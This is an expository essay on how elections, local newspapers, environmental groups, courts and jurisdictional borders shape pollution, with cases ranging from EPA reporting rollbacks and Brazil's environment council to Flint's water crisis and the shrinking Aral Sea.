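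Satellites could replace some of what the embassies provided. The Chicago researchers have tested a system that sends satellite-based pollution alerts to influential users of X, formerly Twitter, in five cities, including Kolkata and Kigali. The alerts appeared on screens about 70,000 times in the first month, which shows some public attention, but the researchers have not yet tested whether the alerts make the air cleaner. Each satellite estimate averages over an area about 40 kilometres across, which is too coarse to identify a particular factory.

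In September 2025, EPA proposed to end most reporting under a separate programme, the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program, which covers more than 8,000 facilities. The National Law Review's *States Continue to Expand GHG Reporting as EPA Delays Federal Requirements Again* reports that EPA has not finalised the repeal, so facilities must still report. But the agency has twice postponed the deadline for reporting 2025 emissions, first from March to October 2026 and then to March 2027. Two environmental groups sued over the second delay. Some businesses have asked EPA to keep the programme, at least in part.

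In February 2026, EPA repealed its greenhouse gas standards for cars and trucks. According to the National Law Review's *EPA Pulls Trigger on Greenhouse Gas Regulatory Rollbacks* (2026), this also ended the requirement that manufacturers test and report emissions under those standards. Opponents have challenged the repeal in court.

Some states are collecting more data themselves. Washington has extended its reporting rules to smaller electricity suppliers, and California has begun to require emissions reports from companies. Colorado created its own forms when EPA's reporting software was not ready. New York has adopted a reporting programme too, but won't enforce its first deadline until the end of 2027. But if the federal repeal goes through, a factory in a state without its own programme could stop reporting.

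It is too early to know how much pollution any of this will cause. Jha and La Nauze measured the effect of embassies starting to publish readings, and stopping may not reverse it. A city that has since built its own monitoring network may lose very little, while one that relied on the embassy may lose its only trustworthy readings. Satellites still observe both kinds of city, so researchers should eventually be able to compare them. Studies of toxic chemicals are a poor guide to the effect of losing greenhouse gas reports, because a plant's neighbours have less reason to complain about carbon dioxide.

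### The loss of local newspapers

American newspapers are also closing faster. The Local News Initiative's *Land of Lincoln, Land of Loss* (2026) reports that Northwestern University counted 170 closures between July 2025 and August 2026. Its previous count, also covering 14 months, was 136, according to Axios' *Independent newspapers disappear as private investment firms take over* (2025). About 5,400 newspapers remain, 40 percent fewer than in 2004. The number of counties with no locally based source of news rose by 26, to 238, the largest yearly increase in at least five years.

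New outlets, including 75 that opened in the past year, have replaced only some of the losses. Surviving newsrooms are also shrinking. Pew Research Center's *McClatchy turns to AI after local newspaper layoffs* reports that the owner of the *Miami Herald* and the *Kansas City Star* is relying more on AI tools after cutting staff. Such tools could help a reporter search thousands of emissions records, which might make coverage of the Toxics Release Inventory less rare. They are less likely to replace a reporter whom plant workers know and trust.

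The estimated 18 percent rise in toxic releases doesn't automatically apply to these closures. Heese and colleagues studied daily newspapers, but most of the recent closures were of small papers, and a small weekly may never have investigated a factory. When the researchers counted mergers and switches to weekly printing or online-only publication as well as closures, the average effect on violations was smaller. The additional pollution will depend on how many large plants operate in the places that lost a newspaper and whether anyone else there checks what those plants release.

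## Civil society, courts and protest

When a town loses its newspaper, an environmental group may be the only organisation outside government that still reads the local factory's emissions reports. Such groups are part of civil society, the organisations that people form voluntarily outside government and business. They can also sue a regulator or follow one permit for ten years, which newspapers rarely do.

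### What a group adds

Suppose a pollutant costs each of 200,000 people $20 a year, and a lawsuit to stop it would cost $50,000. The harm comes to $4 million a year, but nobody would spend $50,000 to save $20 a year. A group with 5,000 members can pay for the case with $10 from each. Most of the people who benefit will still free-ride, but the group needs only one in 40 of them to join.

Environmental groups also bring expertise to decisions that most voters never hear about. The EPA decides one pesticide at a time which may stay on sale, and few people would change their vote over any one of them. *Environmental Pressure Group Strength and Air Pollution* (Binder and Neumayer, 2004) cites a 1992 study of these decisions, which found that lobbying by environmental groups made the agency more likely to cancel a harmful pesticide's registration. The lobbying happened between elections, when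 politicians and the press were probably paying little attention.

### Environmental groups and cleaner air

Binder and Neumayer tested whether countries with more environmental groups per person have cleaner air. They used readings from city monitoring stations in up to 35 countries between 1977 and 1988, and adjusted for income, democracy, literacy and energy use (their rough measure of the strength of business lobbies). A 10 percent increase in groups per person was associated with 5.1 to 9.3 percent less sulphur dioxide, 5.7 percent less smoke and 0.8 to 1.5 percent less of the heavier particles.

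The sulphur dioxide estimate seems too large to reflect the effect of the groups alone. It implies that in a country with ten groups, founding an eleventh would cut concentrations by at least 5 percent. The count also gives the same weight to a club with 50 members as to an organisation with a million, and it omits groups that closed before the directory behind the data was published.

Dirty air may also lead people to form environmental groups, which would make the groups look less effective than they are. Binder and Neumayer dealt with this by predicting the number of environmental groups from the general strength of civil society, measured by indicators such as a country's memberships of international organisations per person. Most of those organisations have nothing to do with air pollution. The estimated effects of environmental groups were similar or larger with this method. But a country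 where many people join organisations may also have a livelier press and more responsive officials, which could reduce air pollution even without environmental groups.

Fredriksson, Neumayer and colleagues (2005) found in *Environmentalism, democracy, and pollution control* that countries with more environmental advocacy groups also had less lead, another local pollutant, in their petrol.

Binder and Neumayer expected groups to have less influence on carbon dioxide, because most of the harm falls on other countries and later generations. But Grant and Vasi (2017), in *Civil Society in an Age of Environmental Accountability*, found that local environmental groups reduced carbon dioxide emissions from US power plants. The groups also reduced emissions indirectly, by making state and local energy-efficiency policies more effective. This is possibly because residents campaign against a coal plant's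 soot, and when the plant burns less coal, its carbon dioxide emissions fall too. But groups may also be more common in places that were already moving away from coal. The study may be hard to repeat, because it used plant-level data from the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program, most of which EPA has proposed to end.

Tanjida Islam's master's thesis, *Do Environmental NGOs Matter?* (2025), found that carbon dioxide emissions rose less or fell more between 2013 and 2022 in US metropolitan areas whose environmental groups had more combined years of activity. Islam doesn't claim that the groups caused this.

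### Where an additional group matters most

An additional environmental group may achieve little if the government would have acted anyway. Böhmelt, Bernauer and Koubi applied this idea to 75 democracies and 250 environmental treaties between 1973 and 2002 in *When and why do environmental non-governmental organizations make a difference?* They expected groups to matter less in countries with a president and winner-takes-all elections, because leaders there need broad support and so would provide more public goods without pressure from these groups. They expected groups to matter more in parliamentary countries with proportional representation, where a party can join the government with a smaller share of the vote.

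Environmental groups made more difference to treaty ratification in the parliamentary countries than in the presidential ones. For a country with about 80 environmental groups, the estimated probability of ratifying a given treaty was about 10 percent under a parliamentary system and about 2.5 percent under a presidential one.

The explanation for this difference is less secure. If presidential governments do more on their own, they should be more likely to ratify treaties when there are hardly any groups. This pattern appears in the published coefficients only after the researchers adjust for factors such as income and trade. Without those adjustments, presidential countries were less likely to ratify even then. Böhmelt and colleagues also warn against reading their results as causal, and treaty ratification is a policy output, not an environmental outcome.

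By the same reasoning, groups could matter more in autocracies than in democracies. Bernauer, Böhmelt and Koubi found this for treaty ratification in 153 countries between 1973 and 2006. But an autocrat can more easily stop groups from forming, so even if each group has a large effect, their total effect could be small.

### Lawsuits and protest

A group that fails to persuade a regulator can sometimes go to court, where a judge has to rule on a valid claim even if most voters oppose it. But the group can sue only if the law allows it. The US Clean Air Act, for example, allows citizens to sue a polluter that breaks an emission limit, or the EPA if it fails to do something the act requires.

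Courts have also ordered governments to reduce emissions. In the Netherlands, the environmental foundation Urgenda and about 900 citizens sued the state. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order to cut greenhouse gas emissions to at least 25 percent below their 1990 level by the end of 2020. The country roughly met the target, but the pandemic and a mild winter helped, so it is hard to say how much the ruling achieved.

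A later government can undo what a group wins in court. In 2007, a coalition of US states, cities and environmental groups persuaded the Supreme Court that greenhouse gases are pollutants under the Clean Air Act. The EPA then set greenhouse gas standards for cars but repealed them in February 2026.

People can protest without a lawyer or a vote. Protests can delay a project, embarrass an official or show that many people are angry enough to give up a day's pay. They put pressure on polluting factories in the late Soviet Union, and residents now use them against data centres. But authorities who don't fear disorder or need the protesters' cooperation may find it easier to arrest the organisers than to make concessions.

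### Seats on Brazil's environment council

Some governments let civil society help make environmental rules. Brazil's National Environment Council (Conama), which includes civil-society representatives, sets national standards on matters such as pollution and environmental permits. In May 2019 a decree by President Jair Bolsonaro's government cut the council from 96 members to 23. Only four of the 23 seats were for civil society, and traditional communities lost their representation, according to the conference paper *O retrocesso ambiental na participação pública*. O Popular's *STF derruba em liminar corte em conselho nacional ambiental* reports that the decree also removed the federal agencies responsible for conservation and water from the council.

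Most kinds of member lost seats when the council shrank from 96 seats to 23, so the change in their shares is more informative than the change in the total. The federal prosecutors' regional office in São Paulo, the Procuradoria Regional da República da 3ª Região (2020), stated that the federal government's share grew. The decree also halved environmental groups' terms to one year and required that they be chosen by lot instead of electing their own representatives. A group picked at random may have no expert on the rule under discussion, and other groups can't re-elect it for good work.

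The Prosecutor-General's office, the Procuradoria-Geral da República (2019), asked the Supreme Court to strike down the decree. It argued that the imbalance was severe enough to distort the council's function and that it violated the principles of equality and direct popular participation. The government replied that the president was free to decide how to organise the council.

The case stalled in March 2021, when a justice appointed by Bolsonaro asked for more time to study it. In December 2021 Justice Rosa Weber suspended the decree until the court's final decision. The government issued a new decree in March 2022, but it did not restore the old arrangements, and the next government acknowledged that the new decree did not comply with Weber's order. In May 2023 the full court ruled the 2019 decree unconstitutional. By then the smaller council had operated for about two and a half years.

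In September 2020 this smaller council revoked three older rules, which covered permits for irrigation and the protection of mangroves, coastal vegetation and land around reservoirs. A Supreme Court justice's vote (STF, 2023) lists the dispute among related environmental cases. The court restored the rules, so the revocation probably did limited damage. Civil society was also a minority on the old council and might have lost the same vote there, but it would have had more members present to object and publicise what was happening.

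Amazon deforestation also rose while the decree was in force, but many other things changed besides the council's membership. According to the same vote, a separate 2019 decree added a conciliation stage to environmental penalty cases and brought them to a halt. Ranchers deciding whether to clear land would probably care more about the halt in penalty cases than about who sat on the council.

The harm from excluding civil society is easier to see in the Amazon Fund, which pays for conservation mainly with Norwegian and German money. In 2019 the environment minister abolished the fund's guiding committee, which included civil-society members and state governors, without telling the donors. This paralysed the fund and froze about 3 billion reais, according to Instituto Socioambiental's *STF forma maioria contra atos de Bolsonaro que excluíram sociedade*. The institute campaigns for Indigenous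 and environmental rights and opposed the government in these disputes. Foreign donors had more leverage than the groups on the committee because the donors could withhold money.

### Killings of environmental defenders

In some countries, people risk their lives by defending land or the environment. The campaign group Global Witness counted at least 124 killed for doing so in 2025, according to its press release on allAfrica (2026). More than three quarters were small-scale farmers, Indigenous people or Afro-descendants, and land disputes triggered more than half of the killings. *An Environmental Defender Is Murdered Every Three Days* (Surma, 2026) reports that 39 of the victims died in Colombia and 26 in Brazil. Mining was the industry most often linked to the killings, and more than a third were allegedly linked to organised crime or contract killers.

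Global Witness normally includes a case only if it has the victim's name, biographical details and a documented connection to a land or environmental issue, as its *Where are defenders being killed?* explains. It sometimes makes an exception when a respected local organisation has compelling evidence of its own. Staff spend a year checking sources against one another and work with more than 30 organisations in over 20 countries, according to its *Documenting killings and disappearances of land and environmental defenders*.

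This method misses murders that nobody reports. Surma notes that Colombia's total is high partly because its relatively open society makes killings easier to verify, while China doesn't appear on the list. The figures therefore can't show whether defenders are safer in democracies or autocracies. The killings in Colombia and Brazil do show that competitive elections don't guarantee defenders' safety.

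Global Witness recorded 142 killings and four disappearances in 2024, and its count of killings fell by 13 percent in 2025. According to the Finnish newspaper Kansan Uutiset's *124 ympäristöaktivistia surmattiin viime vuonna* (2026), this doesn't mean the work has become safer, because governments and other powerful opponents also use criminal charges, surveillance and smear campaigns. These can silence people without attracting as much foreign attention as a murder. Business and Human Rights Centre's *Navigating a global crossroads* (2026) counted 790 attacks of all kinds in 2025 on people who had raised concerns about business, three quarters of them against climate, land or environmental defenders.

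Front Line Defenders, a Dublin-based group, recorded 358 killings of human rights defenders in 2025, and 84 of the victims worked on land and the environment, according to Inside Climate News' *Environmental Defenders Remain Among World’s Most Targeted Activists* (2026). Global Witness attributes differences between organisations' totals to how each one defines and verifies its cases.

### When objectors block clean projects

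The rights that help a village stop a mine can also help it stop a wind farm. Suppose a wind farm would prevent $10 million of harm a year, shared among a million people, and would cost 200 neighbours $5,000 each in noise and spoiled views. The benefit is ten times the cost. But each neighbour has $5,000 at stake and a reason to hire a lawyer, while each beneficiary would gain only $10 and may never hear about the case.

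Delay alone can do considerable harm. A 200-megawatt wind farm averaging 35 percent of capacity produces about 613,000 megawatt-hours a year. If that electricity replaced power from gas plants emitting 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, each year of delay would add about 245,000 tonnes of emissions.

Such opposition is common in the United States. *Prevalence and Predictors of Wind Energy Opposition in North America* (Stokes, Franzblau and colleagues, 2023) found significant opposition to 17 percent of US wind projects between 2000 and 2016. *NEPA Litigation over Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects* (Bennon and Wilson, 2023) found that, among projects big enough to need a full federal environmental review, opponents sued over nearly two-thirds of solar projects, 38 percent of wind projects and 31 percent of power lines. They also sued over more than half of pipelines,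 so restricting lawsuits would speed up fossil-fuel projects as well as clean ones.

Companies can use these rights to protect their profits. In 2021 voters in Maine rejected a power line that would carry Canadian hydropower to Massachusetts. Companies that owned competing power plants had paid for much of the campaign against it. The developer went to court, and construction resumed in 2023.

Some local objections to clean energy are justified. *Energy Transitions Civic Space*, from the civil society law organisation ICNL, points out that renewable projects also cause social and environmental harms and argues that communities should help to assess them. For example, residents may know that a proposed access road would cut off a grazing route. If the developer heard about this early, it could move the road cheaply and avoid a much more expensive lawsuit after construction has begun.

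The people who object may also be unrepresentative of those affected. *Who Participates in Local Government?* (Einstein, Palmer and Glick, 2019) matched speakers at planning meetings in Massachusetts to voter records. Older people, men, homeowners and long-term residents were more likely to speak, and the speakers opposed new housing far more than the general public did. People who would have moved into the new homes often lived elsewhere and had little reason to attend. If they settle on the edge of the city instead, they may drive further to work and live on former farmland or forest.

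Stokes and colleagues found a similar bias in disputes over wind power. Opposition was more likely in US communities with a larger share of white residents. Blocking a wind farm there can keep a gas plant running beside a poorer town whose residents can't afford a lawyer. National environmental groups could speak for that town, but they also depend on donors, who may care more about a famous forest than about the air around a gas plant.

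## Harm to people who have no vote in the decision

People who live across a border or haven't been born can't vote in the elections of the country whose pollution harms them, unlike residents of a poor town beside a gas plant, who can at least vote in the same elections as the people who blocked the wind farm. The same officials decide how much harm to allow to their own voters and to people outside the electorate, so comparing the two is a good test of whether votes protect a commons.

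### Rivers that leave the country

*International Spillovers And Water Quality In Rivers* (Sigman, 2001) used United Nations monitoring data to compare pollution in international and domestic rivers. It found evidence of free riding in biochemical oxygen demand, the amount of oxygen microbes use to break down sewage and other organic waste. When this demand is high, less oxygen is left for fish. According to *Jurisdictional Failures and the Role of Nonprofits in Externality Regulation* (Grant and Langpap, 2026), Sigman found 40 percent more pollution where rivers leave a country.

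That figure is fragile, because Sigman's estimates change when she adjusts for lasting differences between countries. If a small country treats its sewage badly and nearly all its rivers cross a border, its general neglect looks like free riding in the unadjusted estimates. The adjustment addresses this by relying on differences between rivers within the same country, but many countries have few monitored rivers to compare.

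Countries can also influence each other's behaviour without sharing an electorate. In *Trade and Pollution in Shared Resources*, Sigman (2002) tested whether countries that trade more with each other pollute their shared rivers less. An upstream country that sells a lot to its downstream neighbour has something to lose in a dispute, and the neighbour can reward it for cleaner water with a trade concession, which is less politically awkward than a cash payment. She found some evidence of lower pollution in rivers shared by close trading partners, mainly outside the European Union, but the effect was small and not very robust, so trade dependence seems to be a weak substitute for votes here.

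Evidence from dams doesn't depend on where governments put their pollution monitors. Suppose a dam would bring a country $100 million in electricity and irrigation but cost people along the river $120 million in lost water, fish and fertile silt. If all those people live in that country, a government that counts their losses in full won't build it. If $50 million of the loss falls on people downstream in another country, the government may count only the other $70 million and build it.

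Olmstead and Sigman (2015), in *Damming the Commons*, looked for this pattern in the locations of 4,594 large dams in 381 river basins. They compared smaller drainage areas within the same basin, adjusting for differences between countries. Dams were more common in areas upstream of a foreign country. In some of their models the effect was weaker just above the border, possibly because some benefits of a dam there, such as flood control, also reach the neighbour. Treaties and finance from international lenders may reduce the overbuilding, but the evidence is only suggestive. Countries that sign a water treaty may already have been more willing to cooperate.

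### When Brazil moved its county borders

National borders rarely move, so it is hard to separate the effect of a border from the other effects of its location. Brazil's county borders move often. The country had 3,991 counties in 1980 and 5,507 in 2000, because districts broke away to form new counties. Lipscomb and Mobarak (2017), in *Decentralization and Pollution Spillovers*, used these splits to study how a river changes when some of the people downstream stop being a mayor's constituents.

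The theory covers where a county allows pollution as well as how much. If a river flows for 30 kilometres through a county, with 1,000 residents along each kilometre, sewage entering at kilometre 5 passes 25,000 of the mayor's constituents, while sewage entering at kilometre 29 passes only 1,000. A mayor who cares only about the county's own residents will be strict upstream and lenient near the exit. Pollution should therefore rise toward the border and then rise more slowly on the other side, where the next mayor is strict again.

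Lipscomb and Mobarak tested this with 5,989 measurements from 372 pairs of neighbouring monitoring stations. When a county split, the new border could fall close to a station that had been deep inside the county, so they could compare the same stretch of river before and after. Biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of organic pollution, rose by 1.5 to 3 percent for each kilometre closer the river came to the border where it left the county, and by about 3 percent for each additional border the river crossed. The evidence that pollution stops rising on the other side of the border is statistically weaker.

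A typical split puts a new border between a station and the next one downstream, and cuts the distance to the downstream border from 6 kilometres to 3. Lipscomb and Mobarak estimate that this raises biochemical oxygen demand by about 9 percent, from 3.5 milligrams per litre to just under the 4 at which water stops being acceptable for recreation. They add that the average voter might not notice the change.

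Counties don't split at random. A fast-growing district might break away and also produce more sewage, so pollution caused by growth could be wrongly attributed to the new border. Lipscomb and Mobarak therefore adjusted for the decision to split and compared splits that moved the border far with splits that moved it only slightly. They also adjusted for the existing trend on each stretch of river, and found no similar pattern in the years before a split.

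Counties can decide where to tolerate settlements without sewers, but they have much less influence over soil washing off farms. Another check therefore looked at soil in the water, which showed no clear pattern around borders. Satellite images of lights at night showed more settlement near the exits, as the theory predicts, but the extra growth was only about 0.04 percent. That seems too little to explain the pollution by itself, so lenient enforcement probably matters too.

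Splitting a county makes its river dirtier, because people downstream can no longer vote for the government upstream. This happens even though the split should improve representation in some ways. Each resident gets a smaller government in which one vote counts for more, and the two new governments together usually have a larger budget than the old one.

Brazil has tried to give people downstream a say through river basin committees, where upstream and downstream governments negotiate with water users and civil society. Without a committee, pollution rose by 2.1 percent with each kilometre closer to the point where the river left a jurisdiction. With one, it rose by 0.3 percent, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. But the difference between the two rates isn't statistically significant either, and the sample with committees covers only 23 stations. Lipscomb and Mobarak call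 the result suggestive.

The paper also reports that the border effect disappears when the mayors on both sides belong to the same party, but its published coefficients don't seem to support this. They imply that pollution rises by about 3.0 percent per kilometre when the parties differ and 2.9 percent when they are the same.

### Smoke and state lines

The United States has national pollution laws, but states issue most of the permits and do most of the inspections. Grant and Langpap compared rivers within 50 miles of where they leave a state with rivers further inside the state. They built their data around sites that a national survey had chosen at random, so states could not have made their water look better by choosing where to monitor.

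Water quality, measured by dissolved oxygen, was 3.5 percent worse near the exits. The difference in government effort was much larger. Oversight of polluting firms was 38 percent worse, and conservation programmes, which pay for measures such as fencing livestock out of streams, were 9 percent worse. Laxer oversight may have only a small effect on the water because many firms comply anyway, or because much of the pollution comes from farms that need no permit.

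Environmental groups can follow a river across a state line, but state regulators can't. Grant and Langpap estimate that local groups offset between 6 and 40 percent of the border gap, depending on the measure. Like Binder and Neumayer, they accounted for the possibility that groups form where pollution is already bad. Grant and Langpap did this by predicting the groups' activity from the spending of local arts and sports charities. That spending didn't predict water quality in areas with no environmental group nearby, so it seems to be linked to cleaner rivers only through environmental groups.

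Factories can also be built where the wind will carry their smoke to another state's residents. *Gone with the Wind* (Monogan, Konisky and Woods, 2017) compared the locations of major air polluters in the United States with those of other industrial facilities, because many kinds of factory might prefer a site near a border, for instance to use a river for transport. The major air polluters were significantly more likely to be near their state's downwind border. This tendency was stronger among plants with highly toxic emissions, according to the researchers' summary of the study. It was weaker in states with strong environmental programmes, and stronger in states that used economic incentives to attract heavy industry.

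This doesn't show that governors intend to harm their neighbours, since a company may choose the site itself, expecting fewer local residents to object. In either case, people downwind get more of the pollution because they have less influence over the decision.

*Downwind and Out* (Morehouse and Rubin, 2026) found a similar pattern in power plants by comparing their locations with borders and prevailing winds. Decision-makers disproportionately put coal plants where less of the home county or state lay downwind. They didn't do this with gas plants, which pollute less, so a general preference for building near borders probably doesn't explain the pattern.

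Changing where plants are built would solve only part of the problem. According to an earlier summary of *Downwind and Out*, 50 to 75 percent of emissions leave the state within 12 hours. Even a plant in the middle of a state would therefore send much of its pollution to people who can't vote there. A national government represents people on both sides of a state line, so it has more reason than either state to limit such pollution. Most rivers that cross national borders have no equivalent authority.

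### Flint's water under state control

The residents of Flint, Michigan, lost control over their water when the state put an emergency manager in charge of the city in 2011. Flint had lost about half its population since 1960 and was in severe financial trouble. The manager took over the powers of the mayor and city council and answered to the state. Michigan's voters repealed the emergency manager law in a 2012 referendum, but within weeks the legislature passed a similar law with a spending provision that protected it from another referendum.

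In April 2014 Flint stopped buying treated water from Detroit and began treating water from the Flint River to save money until a new pipeline was ready. The city didn't add chemicals to stop the water from corroding its pipes, so lead leached into the drinking water. Residents soon complained about the colour and smell. That October, General Motors stopped using the water at its engine plant because it was corroding parts. Flint didn't return to Detroit's water until October 2015. The paediatrician Mona Hanna-Attisha and colleagues found that the share of young children with elevated lead in their blood had risen from 2.4 to 4.9 percent.

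The Flint Water Advisory Task Force, which Governor Rick Snyder appointed, concluded in its final report of March 2016 that emergency managers, not elected local officials, had decided to draw the city's water from the river. The city council had voted in 2013 to join the new pipeline, but not to use river water in the meantime.

Losing elected control had its clearest effect in March 2015, when Flint's council voted 7 to 1 to return to Detroit's water and the emergency manager refused because of the cost. The terms of a state loan then prevented the city from going back without the state's permission. If the council had still been in charge, residents might have avoided up to seven of their roughly 18 months on river water.

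Moving the decision to the state reduced the political weight of Flint's residents. They could still vote for governor, but they made up only about 1 percent of Michigan's population, so a governor could ignore them at little electoral risk, while a mayor who ignored them would probably lose office.

Regulatory failure explains the original contamination in Flint better than the lack of an elected decision-maker does. The task force placed primary responsibility on the Michigan Department of Environmental Quality, which misapplied the federal rule on lead and told the city that it didn't yet need to control corrosion. The department then dismissed warnings, and the EPA was slow to step in. An elected mayor would have received the same bad advice, and Flint's mayor at the time, who had little power over the decision, publicly welcomed the switch in water source. Washington, D.C., had an elected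 mayor and council when a change in water treatment caused a severe lead problem there in the early 2000s, and most residents didn't learn of it until 2004.

Poverty contributed to the crisis. Flint had old lead pipes and too little money to replace them, and many residents couldn't afford to move or to live on bottled water for long. Poverty was also the reason the state had taken over, so poverty and the loss of local control weren't separate causes. The task force called the crisis a case of environmental injustice because residents of this poor, majority-Black city had not received the same protection as other communities.

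### People who haven't been born

The people of Flint eventually got their elected government back, but future generations can never vote on what happens now. Reserved seats like those in India's forest areas wouldn't help, because nobody from a future generation could fill them.

Governments usually account for the interests of future generations through the discount rate, the percentage by which they reduce the value of a benefit for each year of delay. Suppose a measure costs $1 million now and prevents $100 million of damage in 100 years. At a rate of 5 percent, that benefit is worth about $760,000 today and the government rejects the measure, but at 2 percent it is worth about $13.8 million and the government adopts it. Some discounting is reasonable, since money invested now can grow and later generations may be richer, but the people who would suffer the damage have no say in the rate.

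Some governments have appointed a person to speak for future generations. Under the Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015, public bodies in Wales must set objectives for long-term well-being and take all reasonable steps to meet them. A Future Generations Commissioner advises these bodies, reviews their decisions and makes recommendations. A body must follow a recommendation unless it has a good reason not to or finds another way to achieve the same end, and it must publish its response.

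The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales can't veto a decision or fine anyone. Welsh ministers appoint the commissioner and provide the budget, and the Welsh parliament could abolish the post. Courts have done little to enforce the Well-being of Future Generations Act. When campaigners used it to challenge a school closure, a High Court judge refused to let the case proceed and described the act's duties as vague and aspirational. A commissioner's influence therefore depends on officials being embarrassed to ignore advice, and it could be weaker if AI systems made the decisions.

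Sophie Howe, Wales's first future generations commissioner, opposed a motorway relief road south of Newport that would have crossed protected wetlands. First Minister Mark Drakeford rejected the road in 2019, although the inspector who led the public inquiry had recommended it. The decision is the best-known sign of the commissioner's influence. Drakeford gave weight to the environmental damage, but he also said the road cost too much, so he might have rejected it without a commissioner.

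There is little evidence that the Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 has had a wider effect. In 2020 the Auditor General for Wales found that public bodies could give examples of applying the act but hadn't yet systematically changed how they worked. National emissions can't show whether the act worked either, because they also change for other reasons. In 2024, for example, Tata Steel removed one of the largest sources of emissions in Wales when it closed the last blast furnace at Port Talbot, mainly for commercial reasons.

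A guardian with more power might not last. In 2001, Israel's parliament created a commissioner for future generations, who could delay bills by demanding time to comment on them. Parliament left the post empty after the first commissioner's term ended in 2006, and later abolished it.

There is also a principled objection to such guardians. Pitkin's definition requires a representative to be responsive to the people represented, and the unborn can't tell a commissioner what they want or dismiss a bad one. They would probably want a stable climate and clean water. It is much less clear whether they would want a particular road that might damage a wetland but make their region richer. A guardian is therefore easier to justify for preventing irreparable harm than for settling ordinary disputes about public spending.

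### A river with its own guardians

New Zealand gave the Whanganui River legal personhood in 2017, as part of a settlement with the Māori tribes of the river, who had pursued their claims since the nineteenth century. The river, under the name Te Awa Tupua, can own property and go to court. Two people jointly represent it, one nominated by the tribes and the other by the government. They hold the parts of the riverbed that the state used to own. Officials whose decisions affect the river must take its legal status and values into account.

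This lets a guardian complain on the river's behalf without first proving a personal loss. In the earlier example of a polluting factory, the town's residents could sue only over harm to themselves, while a guardian could also object to damage that no living person had yet suffered.

But the guardians can't order people to stop using the river. The act preserves existing property rights and permits, including those that let a hydroelectric scheme divert water from the river's upper reaches until 2039. It also doesn't give the river ownership of its water. The guardians don't control the hill country, including farms, where erosion produces much of the river's silt. Parliament could also change the law, although breaking a settlement with the tribes would be politically damaging.

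This kind of protection was much less secure in India. A state high court declared the Ganges and Yamuna rivers legal persons in March 2017. The state government objected that it was unclear who would be liable if a river flooded and killed someone, and the Supreme Court suspended the ruling within four months.

Nobody has yet shown that legal personhood made the Whanganui River cleaner. The clearest changes so far are in who takes part in decisions. Any improvement in the river would be hard to attribute to personhood alone, because the settlement also included tens of millions of dollars and gave the tribes a formal role in planning for the river. There is also no similar river without guardians for a fair comparison. Members of the tribes vote, organise and depend on the river themselves. Future generations may benefit from their efforts, but a river without such a community might get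 much less from the same legal status.

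## The Soviet environmental record

The people who fished the Aral Sea lived under the same government that diverted the rivers feeding it, but they had little more influence over those rivers than foreigners would have had. Until 1989, Soviet elections offered voters a single approved candidate. Censors controlled the press, and people who organised a protest risked prison. The Soviet Union is therefore a good case for studying what happens to a commons when people have almost no way to influence their government. But it also had a planned economy, a huge arms industry and cheap energy, any of which might have caused the same damage.

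### How the Aral Sea shrank

The Aral Sea is a salt lake in the Central Asian desert, on the border between Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan. No river flows out of it, so its size depends on evaporation and on how much water two rivers, the Amu Darya and Syr Darya, bring in. In 1960 it was the fourth-largest lake in the world. The table uses measurements from Micklin, Aladin and colleagues (2020), in *The Aral Sea*.

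| Year | Area (km²) | Share of 1960 area | Volume (km³) | Share of 1960 volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 67,499 | 100% | 1,089 | 100% |
| 1976 | 55,700 | 83% | 763 | 70% |
| 1989 | 39,734 | 59% | 364 | 33% |
| 2018 | 9,668 | 14% | 79 | 7% |

Irrigation caused most of the loss, though farmers had irrigated the region for thousands of years without draining the sea. Micklin (1988), in *Desiccation of the Aral Sea*, explains that much of the water they took would otherwise have evaporated from the flooded river deltas or gone into the plants there before reaching the sea. By the 1960s there was no more of this water left to use. New canals then carried water far into the desert, and little of it drained back to the rivers. The Karakum Canal alone took 225 cubic kilometres between 1956 and 1986, about a fifth of the sea's volume in 1960. Dry years reduced the rivers' flow further. The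 rivers brought the sea an average of 55 cubic kilometres a year before 1960, about 5 in the early 1980s and almost nothing in 1986.

As the water became saltier, 20 of the 24 native fish species disappeared. The commercial catch fell from 48,000 tonnes in 1957 to zero by the early 1980s, and canneries in the former ports survived on fish brought from the Atlantic, Pacific and Arctic oceans. Micklin cites a report that the fishery had directly or indirectly supported 60,000 jobs in the 1950s. Siegelbaum says in *Desiccation of the Aral Sea*, an essay for a Soviet history website, that commercial fishing employed 3,000 people in the late 1960s. The figures are for different years and probably count different jobs, so the number of people who lost their livelihoods is uncertain.

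In the 1980s, wind carried an estimated 43 million tonnes of salt a year, some of it toxic to crops, off the dry bed of the Aral Sea. With less water to moderate the climate, the growing season in the northern Amu Darya delta became about ten days shorter. Irrigation meant for cotton had therefore forced cotton farms there to switch to rice.

The damage to health is harder to measure. Siegelbaum reports that 60 of every 1,000 babies born in Karakalpakstan, the part of Uzbekistan south of the sea, died in infancy in the late 1980s, the highest rate in the Soviet Union. Poverty and poor medical care could explain some of these deaths. In *Organochlorine Pesticides and Salinity in Karakalpakstan, Uzbekistan*, Bartrem, Kurbanov and colleagues (2025) note that few health surveys had measured what people were exposed to. All 50 of the water samples they took in 2023 and tested for pesticides had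 at least one long-lasting pesticide or breakdown product above the level at which US regulators would investigate further. These results show that the hazard remained after the Soviet Union collapsed, but not how many people it has made ill.

### A planned sacrifice

According to Micklin, Soviet planners preparing to expand irrigation in the 1950s and 1960s predicted that the Aral Sea would shrink. A number of experts considered this a good trade because they calculated that a cubic metre of river water would earn far more if used for irrigation than if it flowed into the sea. Some thought it desirable for the sea to end up as a pool of brine.

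Their calculation counted products such as fish but left out most other losses. Suppose a given amount of water would earn 50 rubles on cotton or 10 rubles in fish, and keeping it from the sea would also do 45 rubles of damage to pasture, health and crops. Letting the water reach the sea is then worth 5 rubles more, but a calculation that counts only cotton and fish favors cotton. The planners expected the salt on the seabed to form a hard crust and stay in place, but no crust had formed by the late 1980s. They ignored a few scientists who warned of serious harm.

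The ambition to use all of the water predated these plans. Siegelbaum quotes Usman Yusupov, the head of Uzbekistan's Communist Party, who complained in 1939 that the Amu Darya emptied into the Aral "without benefit" while farmland lacked water. *Soviet Water Policy Management* (Rozengurt, Tolmazin and Douglas, 1989) describes a doctrine that gave the "leading sector" of the economy control over a resource that others also used. The doctrine allowed environmental losses if a project served the state's political or strategic goals. In Central Asia, this meant that cotton took priority over fish.

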